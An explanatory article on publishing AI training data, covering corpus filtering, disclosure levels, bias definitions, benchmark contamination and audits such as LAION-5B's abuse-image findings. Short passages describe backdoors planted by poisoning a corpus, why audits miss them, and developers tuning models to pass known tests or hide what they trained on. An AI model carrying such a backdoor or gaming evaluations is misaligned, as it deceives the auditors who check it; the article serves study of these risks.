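# Publishing AI Training Data: What It Reveals About Bias and Risk, and Why It Is Hard for Large Models

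## What training data is and what publishing it can mean

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. Chatbots learn mostly from text, and image generators learn from pictures with captions. The large models behind these products are called foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. All the text or images used to train a model make up its corpus. Developers measure a text corpus in tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text before training. A token is about three quarters of an English word. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a corpus usually contains 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, so the largest hold about 15 trillion words.

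Most leading AI developers keep their training data private. Many researchers and lawmakers think they should publish it so that outsiders can look for biases and dangers. This demand is vague, because a developer could publish anything from a one-paragraph description to several terabytes of the data itself, and outsiders can learn very different things from each.

### From web crawl to corpus

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the ones before it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves.

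Most of the web text used in pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages for anyone to download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a typical month's crawl, which collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, so the archive holds many copies of the same pages. Much of it is also useless as text, since only 58% of the archived captures yield at least 500 characters of readable writing, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

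Developers therefore cut the raw crawl down heavily. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and gives the number of documents left after almost every step. The developers began with 104 crawls, which held 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that a language classifier did not identify as English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut passages that recur across pages, such as headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion.

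The team then selected pages, using one classifier to sort them into 24 topics and another to score their quality. They trained the quality classifier to score text higher if it resembled collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations more than ordinary web pages. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should score best. That mixture was weighted heavily toward science and software. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

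The final mix had 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. The rest was mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia (0.04% of the total). The mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original crawls.

Other developers choose different pages from the same archive. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web portion of the earlier OLMo 2 models' training data was the top tenth of an already filtered corpus, as ranked by a quality classifier. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) pooled three public corpora derived from Common Crawl, along with other sources. Deduplication, including near-copies, removed only 11.6% of the pooled tokens, which suggests that the three selections only partly overlap. A developer who names "Common Crawl" as a source therefore tells outsiders very little about which pages the model learned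 from.

### The data of post-training

Many developers now add a shorter training stage between pretraining and post-training, using more carefully selected data. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic (written by other AI models). Post-training uses several kinds of data.

Example answers pair a request with a good response for the model to imitate. People originally wrote many of these, but models now write a large share. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.25 million examples. Ettinger and colleagues took the questions largely from public collections and had other models produce most of the answers. Preference judgements record which of two answers to the same request a human rater or another model chose as better.

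Conversations with real users are another source. Olmo 3's training data includes some 76,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Commercial developers have far larger private collections. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six chatbot developers and concluded that all six train on their users' chats. Until September 2025, one of them, Anthropic, did so only if the user had opted in.

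The last kind is a task with an automatic reward, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes attempts, software checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. An outsider who obtains this data sees the problems and perhaps the checking software, but not the text the model learns from, because the model generates that text during training.

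### Open weights, closed data

Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers (also called weights) that determine its output. A model is open-weight if its developer lets people download these numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, but nobody can read the training corpus by opening the file of weights.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the criterion for corpus size, two met the criterion for breakdown by language, and none gave outsiders enough information to rebuild the data. Later releases sometimes disclose less than earlier ones. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion of each, while its later Llama reports give only broader descriptions or categories. Fully open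 models such as Olmo 3 come with their parameters, their training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it.

### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a developer can disclose training data into five levels, according to what the developer hands over. Information about the dataset and information about its supply chain are documentation, which describes the data without providing it. Membership queries, samples and full copies give access to the data itself.

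The level matters because people have different questions about the data. For example, a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book, while an auditor from outside the team that built the corpus suspects that it rarely mentions Roma people.

| Level | What the developer provides | Was the novel used? | Is the group under-represented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | Sources, size, processing, presence of personal or copyrighted material | Only if it names a collection that others can search | No |
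| Supply-chain information | How and from whom the data came, licences, vendors, workers | Only if a licence or purchase record identifies the book | No |
| Membership query | A yes or no for a given document | Yes | No |
| Sample access | Part of the corpus | Only by luck | Yes, if the sample is random and large enough |
| Full access | The entire corpus as used in training | Yes | Yes |

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what creators such as the novelist want as compensation, control and credit. Documentation is seldom enough to get them these. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Its later summary for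 Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) is more detailed, naming the company's web crawler and dating the collection from March 2024 to July 2026. But it describes the content that the crawler may encounter as including "most forms of publicly available online data", which is too broad to be of use to a novelist.

Documentation helps more when it names something specific. The Pile, a public corpus, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. If a developer admits to using Books3, the novelist can search a copy of it for their novel. This often fails because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, developers mix and repackage datasets until the record of where a text came from is gone.

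A membership query directly addresses the novelist's question, but it can produce false matches. Reviews quote novels, and short or common sentences can appear in other texts, so the novelist should look up long, distinctive passages. The developer also runs the lookup, and the novelist cannot verify a "no" without seeing the corpus. A sample is much less useful for this purpose. Along with its full corpus, the Olmo team released a reduced version of about 150 billion tokens, roughly a fortieth of the whole. If a book appeared once in a corpus, a random sample of that proportion would contain it about one time in forty, so its absence from the sample would be almost no evidence that it was missing from the corpus.

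An auditor, by contrast, needs a random sample. A list of sources doesn't show how many documents mention a group. With membership queries, the auditor could look up a thousand known pages about Roma people, find six hundred of them, and still not know what share of the corpus such pages make up. A random sample can estimate that share. If the true share is *p* and the sample has *n* documents, the typical error of the estimate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Suppose one document in a thousand mentions the group. A sample of 100,000 will contain about a hundred such documents, which puts the share between roughly 0.08% and 0.12% with 95% confidence. The error doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so for this purpose a corpus of trillions of tokens is no harder to sample than a small one. But the sample must be random. Shen and colleagues also count a few illustrative documents as sample access,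 and an auditor could not estimate proportions from examples the developer chose.

Full access serves both, provided the developer releases the data the model actually trained on. The Olmo team published both its pool of cleaned sources and the final mix. Code makes up about 1.5% of the pool but 7% of the mix, because the team repeated it about three times. Counts taken from the pool would therefore misrepresent what the model trained on.

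Disclosure laws have so far mostly asked for documentation, one of three gaps that Shen and colleagues find between such laws and their aims.

### Data bias and model bias

An auditor looks for bias in the corpus, but the people it may harm encounter it in the model, so data bias and model bias need separate names. Standard definitions tend to merge the two. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the International Organization for Standardization, under which data bias is any property of the data that, if unaddressed, makes AI systems work better or worse for different groups. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines bias in a language model as systematic deviations that reflect disparities, stereotypes or inaccuracies in its training data. Both definitions assume the link between data and model that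 someone inspecting a corpus would need to prove. The first therefore excludes a skew in the data that never affects a system, and the second excludes a slant in the model that came from the training method.

Data bias is a systematic skew in who or what appears in a corpus, or in what appears alongside them. Model bias is a systematic skew in a trained model's outputs or internal associations. Defining them separately lets researchers measure whether one leads to the other. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. For example, a developer can offset a skew without changing the documents by giving those with minority views extra weight during training.

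Another kind of bias, representation bias, concerns how often a group appears in the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, and most of the rest were unclear. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) defines this kind of bias as a divergence from a known or assumed reference population, so calling those shares biased requires choosing a population to compare them with. An auditor could reach three different verdicts by comparing a corpus with the world's population, the speakers of its language or the likely users of the product.

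Bias in association concerns what a group appears with. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ]

A value of zero means no association, and a positive value means that the two appear together more often than chance would predict. Counting mentions of women and men does not reveal such associations, because a corpus could mention both equally often and still describe the women in hospitals as nurses and the men there as surgeons. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M images with crime-related words in their captions showed men more often than expected from men's share of the collection.

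Bias in opinion means leaning to one side of a contested question. A corpus leans this way when it has more documents for a policy than against it, and a model does when its answers keep taking the same side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, score a model's position on a policy from −1 to 1, where a score near zero means the model wavers between agreeing and disagreeing. They call the result a "stance" because readers often take "bias" to mean a fault that needs correcting, and it is not obvious what the correct balance of opinion is.

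Bias in performance means that a system works worse for some people than for others. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as poorer understanding or less rich language for particular social groups or varieties of a language. Only models can have this bias, since a corpus performs no task. A shortage of text in a dialect is a plausible cause. An auditor who finds that shortage has found a bias in representation, but would still have to test the model on the dialect to learn whether it does worse.

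## The argument for publishing training data

The case for opening training data to outsiders rests on four premises:

1. Some of the harm a model does comes from its training data.
2. People can recognise the faults responsible by examining the data.
3. Outsiders will find faults that the developer has missed or hidden.
4. Once outsiders find a fault, the developer will correct it, or the fear of exposure will make developers more careful in the first place.

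The argument needs all four. If outsiders found only what developers already knew, for example, developers could simply check their own data.

Each premise can be tested. If harm comes from the data, changing the data and retraining the model should change the harm. If the harm persists, its source is probably elsewhere, such as the training method. If people can recognise faults in the data, auditors should be able to examine a corpus and predict how a model trained on it will go wrong. Harmless-looking documents that damage a model would count against this premise, as would alarming documents that have no effect.

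If the premise about outsiders is right, audits of public datasets should turn up serious problems that the creators had not reported. The premise would look weak if the creators had already described most of these problems, or if hardly anyone audited the datasets. Finally, if exposure works, developers should repair or withdraw faulty datasets, and those who expect scrutiny should filter more carefully. Evidence against this would be that datasets stay in use after their faults become known, or that developers respond to criticism by publishing less.

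Even if all four premises are true, they only show that some outsiders should have access, which a developer could provide by letting a few auditors inspect the data privately. The argument for publishing the data to everyone also depends on some members of the public being able to find things those auditors would miss.

### Where the argument comes from

Two groups of researchers made early versions of the argument in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper proposed that the creators of a dataset answer similar questions, including why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what nobody should use it for. It argued for this because biases in a dataset can spread through a whole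 system. One of its examples of a biased system was commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The software was nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) compares a model trained on bad data to the fruit of a poisoned tree. It notes that developers often discover a bias only after they have built and released a model, when it may already have hurt people and the work of building it is lost. Checking the data first wastes less work, but only 47% of the paper's survey respondents said they did any such analysis. The prototype label displayed statistics and correlations for a dataset, much as a food label lists nutrients, but it handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows.

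Both groups wrote mainly to help people who build datasets or choose them for a project, rather than to catch careless or dishonest developers. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They also warned that it cannot fully solve the problem of bias, partly because finding bias often requires demographic details about the people in the data that the dataset's creators may not have.

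Later work on foundation models puts more weight on outside scrutiny and deterrence. Longpre and colleagues describe the risks of AI as "fundamentally tied" to training data and to how people use the models. They add that the public can pressure companies over their choice of data only if it can see those choices. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list things outsiders could learn from how a developer obtained its data, including whether it contains child sexual abuse material, whether attackers could have tampered with it, and whether the owners consented. They argue that policy should often favour disclosure to the public, since citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

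All four works mainly recommend documentation. But documentation leaves out any fault the developer has missed or wants to hide, so anyone who accepts the premise about outsiders has a reason to ask for the data itself.

### Testing the model instead

The main rival view is that auditors should test the model's behaviour rather than examine its training data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them send the system any input and see the output, but not how the system works.

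Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that screens job applications treats women and men differently. The auditor sends it 10,000 applications under women's names and 10,000 similar ones under men's names, and compares how many it accepts. Cen and Alur treat such an audit as a hypothesis test. In this case, the auditor presumes that the model treats both groups alike, and decides in advance how strong the evidence must be to overturn that presumption. If the model accepts about half of all applications, the typical chance error in the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap of two points or more about once in 200 audits.

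This evidence has a big advantage over anything an auditor could find in the corpus, because it concerns the system that people use. A shortage of successful women in the training data would only be a reason to suspect the model. Cen and Alur also list practical advantages. The developer does not have to reveal proprietary data, and auditors can run the test before release. The same test works on different systems and still works after the developer changes the training process. The test is also cheaper than other kinds of audit.

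Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide the evidence that an injured person needs in court. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add that the results depend on which inputs the evaluators choose, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. They want auditors to see the model's inner workings and information about its development, including the training data, so that they can trace problems to their source and design better tests. They also note that developers have lobbied for black-box audits. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

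### When the test is in the training data

Behavioural tests can also be unreliable when a model has trained on their questions, because it may score well by remembering the answers. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) define this overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. Overlap arises easily because researchers post their tests on the web and developers' crawlers collect them. It can affect published tests for bias as well as those for mathematics.

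Outsiders can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour alone that its training data contained test problems. OpenAI reported a strong result for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said that the test was uncontaminated. Outsiders then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This strongly suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the older problems, although the newer ones could also be harder. The comparison was possible only because the problems had dates.

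Researchers have developed more general methods that need no access to the data. One is to give the model the name of a test and the beginning of a question, and check whether it completes the question word for word. Another is to check whether the model assigns a low probability to unusually few of the words in a question. A third is to check whether the model has memorised the published order of the questions. Zhang and colleagues consider all of these limited, because some work only if the text appeared many times in training, and a developer could train the model not to reveal what it was trained on.

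Outsiders can search published training data directly for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3 and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They used software that matches texts by meaning, and for two programming tests they had another AI model judge whether the closest matches posed the same problem. They found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the post-training data. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for its models, and has since fixed the error.

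Spiesberger and colleagues also found differently worded equivalents of every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and of 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching text, which rarely catches a rewording. The best standard method the researchers tried removed only 6.5% of the reworded Codeforces problems, and none removed even 1% of the MBPP ones.

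Keeping some test questions secret may not solve this problem. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded questions from one half of a reasoning test called MuSR. The models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the reworded questions. For one model, part of this gap arose because the version without them got worse during training. Scores on secret questions in the same style as the public ones could therefore also overstate a model's general reasoning ability.

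Access to the data does not fully settle whether a score reflects real ability either. The search showed that reworded questions were present, but the researchers needed training experiments to find out how much those questions affected scores. Training on reworded MBPP questions also raised a model's score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning than memorization.

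Zhang and colleagues would accept a weaker form of disclosure, in which developers keep the training data private but publish statistics on its overlap with test data. Of the 30 models they examined in 2024, four had public training data and five had published overlap analyses. The accuracy of such statistics depends on how the developer searches for overlap. String matching, the common method, misses translations and paraphrases, and it flags stock phrases that happen to appear in a test. Outsiders with the data can try other methods, which is how Spiesberger and colleagues found overlap that the Olmo team's filters had missed.

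### Harms nobody has thought to test for

A behavioural test can find a harm only if someone chooses an input that produces it. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures outside the usual tests. An extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

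People who read the training data can find problems they hadn't thought to test for. For example, an auditor reading a random sample of the health pages in a corpus might notice that many of them advertise the same herbal remedy. The auditor could then ask the model about the remedy to see whether it repeats the advertisements.

This works best for common faults. Suppose an attacker planted 250 documents in a corpus of 3 billion to create a backdoor. A random sample of 100,000 documents would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them, and the auditor might not recognise one that was included. A search of the whole corpus could find them, but only if the auditor knew what to search for, so both methods can miss a rare fault that nobody suspects.

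### Whether seeing gives understanding or power

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) reject the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency for algorithms in general, several of which apply to training data.

Publishing training data does not guarantee that outsiders will understand a system. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as "gorillas", its engineers could not say exactly where the fault lay, even though they had complete access to the system. Outsiders with only the training data would have less information. An organisation can also release so much data that nobody can find the important parts, whether by accident or to hide something incriminating. And since developers keep changing their systems, even a full set of training data shows only how a system was at one moment.

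The effect of transparency also depends on power, because exposure changes an organisation's conduct only if shame can hurt it or somebody can force it to act. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency. They warn that people may become more cynical if an abuse continues after everyone knows about it. They also object that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information.

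Very few people who use Olmo 3 could search its training data, but journalists and researchers can do it for them. Spiesberger and colleagues searched it using eight specialised processors for about two days, then explained what they found. Such searches depend on somebody having the skill, money and motive to do them. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and publishing a corpus does not create one.

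The reply is less convincing about power. The Olmo team corrected its data after outsiders found the ZebraLogic questions, but it works for a non-profit institute that had chosen to be open. A company could ignore the same finding unless customers, a court or a regulator cared about it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is often insufficient without other means of verification. Shen and colleagues draw on research into why mandated disclosures fail, and doubt that disclosure alone changes what developers do.

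Publishing training data may also penalize developers for being open. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that readers will think Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, when it is one of the few models that outsiders can check. If openness mainly brings criticism that secretive competitors avoid, developers have a reason to keep their data private.

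## What audits of public datasets have found

Researchers have audited public datasets for years. Their results are the best evidence on whether outsiders find faults that a dataset's creators missed, and whether anyone then fixes them. The audits from before 2025 are dated, because newer models have replaced most of those trained on the data, but enough time has passed to see what many of these audits led to.

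### Offensive labels in ImageNet and Tiny Images

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million web images in 21,841 categories, which researchers have long used to train software to recognise what a picture shows. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to discard those that didn't match. This method works well for objects such as coffee tables, but less well for the 2,832 categories that described people. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes a project that let people upload photographs of themselves and see which of ImageNet's categories software would assign them. The labels included "rape suspect" and "alcoholic".

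Yang, Qinami and colleagues, a group that included some of ImageNet's creators, then audited the dataset's categories for people in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Twelve graduate students flagged every category that was offensive or could cause offence if misapplied. The 1,593 categories they flagged, out of 2,832, held 600,040 images. Only 158 of the remaining 1,239 described something visible. Nobody can tell from a photograph that someone is a philanthropist, for example, so such labels are mostly guesses. The group planned to delete the flagged categories and advised developers to train only on the 158.

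The team that built ImageNet in 2009 removed the categories marked as offensive in WordNet, but it took ten years to deal with the other offensive ones. The damage was probably limited, because most researchers used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which described people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

80 Million Tiny Images also took its categories from WordNet. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported that nobody had audited the dataset and that some of its categories were named with racist and misogynistic slurs. After the press covered a draft of their paper, the curators withdrew the whole dataset. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the curators explained that the dataset was too large, and its 32 by 32 pixel images too small, for people to inspect by eye.

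### Filters that remove some groups more than others

An audit of a finished corpus cannot show what its developers filtered out. Two audits therefore compared datasets before and after filtering.

The first audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and used to train language models. The Google researchers had published the scripts for building C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues published copies of the corpus at several stages of filtering.

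One filter deleted about 30 million of 395 million documents because they contained at least one word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

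They also used software to estimate each document's variety of English. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels are rough because the software was trained on tweets rather than web pages, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

African American English would have been scarce in C4 even without the filter, however. Documents in that dialect made up only 0.07% of the final corpus, and if the filter removed 42% of them, their share beforehand was about 0.11%. The filter was also especially likely to delete documents that mentioned sexual orientations. When Dodge and colleagues read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual, including some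 that discussed same-sex marriage.

The audit unexpectedly found that the largest single source of text was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using word lists as filters. They also published a copy of the corpus without the word-list filter, so other developers could follow the advice without rebuilding the corpus.

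The second audit covered CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl. The academic project DataComp released it so that researchers could compare ways of filtering. Many researchers use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its image, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to a version with 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, as the DataComp team had done.

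CLIP had been trained on English captions, and filtering with it favoured them. English captions made up 35.5% of the total before filtering, and 48% of them passed, which works out to about 57% of the captions that remained. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities.

Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-recognition software and analysed the 11,000 or so that showed exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more images male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. A second labelling method, based on CLIP, gave a smaller gap that also widened, from about 26% to 39%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already scarce. The pattern did not hold for race. Images that CLIP associated with Black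 faces passed the filter most often, although White faces were far more common.

These differences in what survived do not prove that CLIP reacted to the people. Pictures of one group may come from websites with worse captions. Hong and colleagues suspect that CLIP favours whatever resembles its training data, but could not check because OpenAI has never released that data.

They also tested whether an earlier filter had removed sexual content, as the DataComp team intended. Among about 400,000 captions from websites whose type they could identify, they found 211 that were sexually explicit, all from sites classed as adult or violent. At that rate, the full pool would contain nearly 7 million such captions.

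### Whether hateful content grows with scale

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether larger datasets contain a higher proportion of bad examples. If they do, that would weaken some developers' argument that a large enough dataset makes careful selection unnecessary because good examples will outweigh the bad ones. The paper compared two datasets from LAION, a German non-profit: LAION-400M, and LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion images with English captions.

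The researchers drew 3.2 million random captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They used a language model to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone, and counted a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded one half. The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. With samples this large, the difference is far greater than chance would produce. A later version of the study, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), reports that the larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold the researchers tested.

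It is less clear that size was the cause. LAION had used a looser CLIP filter for the larger dataset, accepting captions that scored as low as 0.28 instead of 0.30, and Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. Two datasets are also too few to establish a trend. The measure is crude too, since the software gave high hate scores to pornographic captions and rated a joke about burning a pair of trousers as probably aggressive. The audit does establish that nobody should assume a dataset is as clean as a smaller one built in a similar way.

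The change in the models was much larger. Birhane and colleagues showed 597 portraits of volunteers to two CLIP-style models of the same design, one trained on each dataset. Each model had to match every face to one of eight labels, which were "human being" and seven offensive terms such as "criminal" and "gorilla". The model trained on the smaller dataset labelled 14% of the Black men as criminals, and the model trained on the larger one labelled 77.4% of them as criminals. A rise of 0.05 percentage points in hateful captions is unlikely to have caused this by itself. The datasets differed in many other ways, and a test in which seven of the eight options are insults exaggerates any preference a model has.

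LAION withdrew both datasets at the end of 2023, but because of a different audit.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-2B-en is part of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion entries. Each entry contains a link to an image on the web, the image's caption, and some scores calculated by software. Anyone who wants to train a model on LAION-5B has to download the images from the original websites. Stability AI helped fund the dataset and used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, one of the first image generators that people could run on their own computers.

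People had suspected that the dataset linked to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility as early as 2021. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023. But this evidence was anecdotal, and searching for such images is illegal, even to report them. One person who had noticed suspicious captions could not get anyone to act, and went to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the abuse of online services.

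David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, started work in September 2023 and published the results that December as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Thiel explained how the team avoided viewing or storing any of the images in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

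The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It can still find a match if someone has slightly altered the image. Thiel's team sent links to the service, which fetched and checked the images. At the default limit of five checks a second, covering the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose what to check. The tipster's examples produced no matches. The team then tried the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe, and found matches.

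The team passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material, to confirm which matches were correct. LAION-5B stores a numerical description of each image, so the team could then search for entries with descriptions similar to those of the confirmed cases. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. Software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, searched for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked the most likely ones. Finally, the team compared the dataset's exact image fingerprints with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

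These methods turned up 3,226 suspected instances, according to Gizmodo. Outside checks confirmed that 1,008 links still worked and led to actual or likely abuse images. About 30% of all the links the team checked were already dead, so the training data of earlier models probably included more abuse images. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

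LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) said it distributed only links and had filtered them for illegal content before release. Thiel agreed that LAION had tried, but said some of its filter words made little sense, such as "underaged", which people who share abuse images do not use. Thiel thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was building the dataset.

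LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, yet LAION learned of the report from Bloomberg journalists one day before publication. Gizmodo reported instead that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy. Security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty system before they tell the public. There was a strong reason to do so here, because the dataset was a public list that included working links to abuse images.

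Publishing a corrected version of LAION-5B was difficult because anyone with the old version could compare the two and use the missing entries as a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed far more than the illegal links. It deleted about 65 million entries that its software rated as probably unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words, so the illegal links are hidden among millions of lawful ones. Owners of old copies can safely delete whatever is missing from the new version. LAION released this version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, along with a stricter one that leaves out most sexual content.

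To find the illegal links, LAION compared its fingerprints with more than 16 million supplied by the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with another list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million entries. At least 1,089 of these matched only Thiel's list, so LAION would have missed nearly half of them without the outside audit.

The figure of 2,236 covers only images that somebody had already catalogued, and LAION matched exact fingerprints, a method that misses a file if any detail of it has changed. LAION's claim that 2,236 is an upper bound and refutes claims of many thousands is therefore too strong. LAION is right, however, that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then.

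Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the trained models, which editing the dataset cannot fix. The report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. There were probably thousands of these, because users had kept training it on their own images, mostly to make it better at pornography. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

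PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that eight months later, Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion with Stability AI, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The removal did not affect copies of the model, or models derived from it, that people had already downloaded.

Removing the illegal images before training might not have prevented this misuse. Thiel attributes the models' ability to produce abuse images partly to training on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, which a model can combine. The audit established that the dataset contained abuse images, but not how much they contributed to what the models could do.

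### State media in text corpora

The newest audits look at who wrote the text, and several concern governments. The most thorough is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It uses CulturaX, a public corpus made from web crawls with 189.5 million documents in Chinese, because commercial developers do not disclose their corpora.

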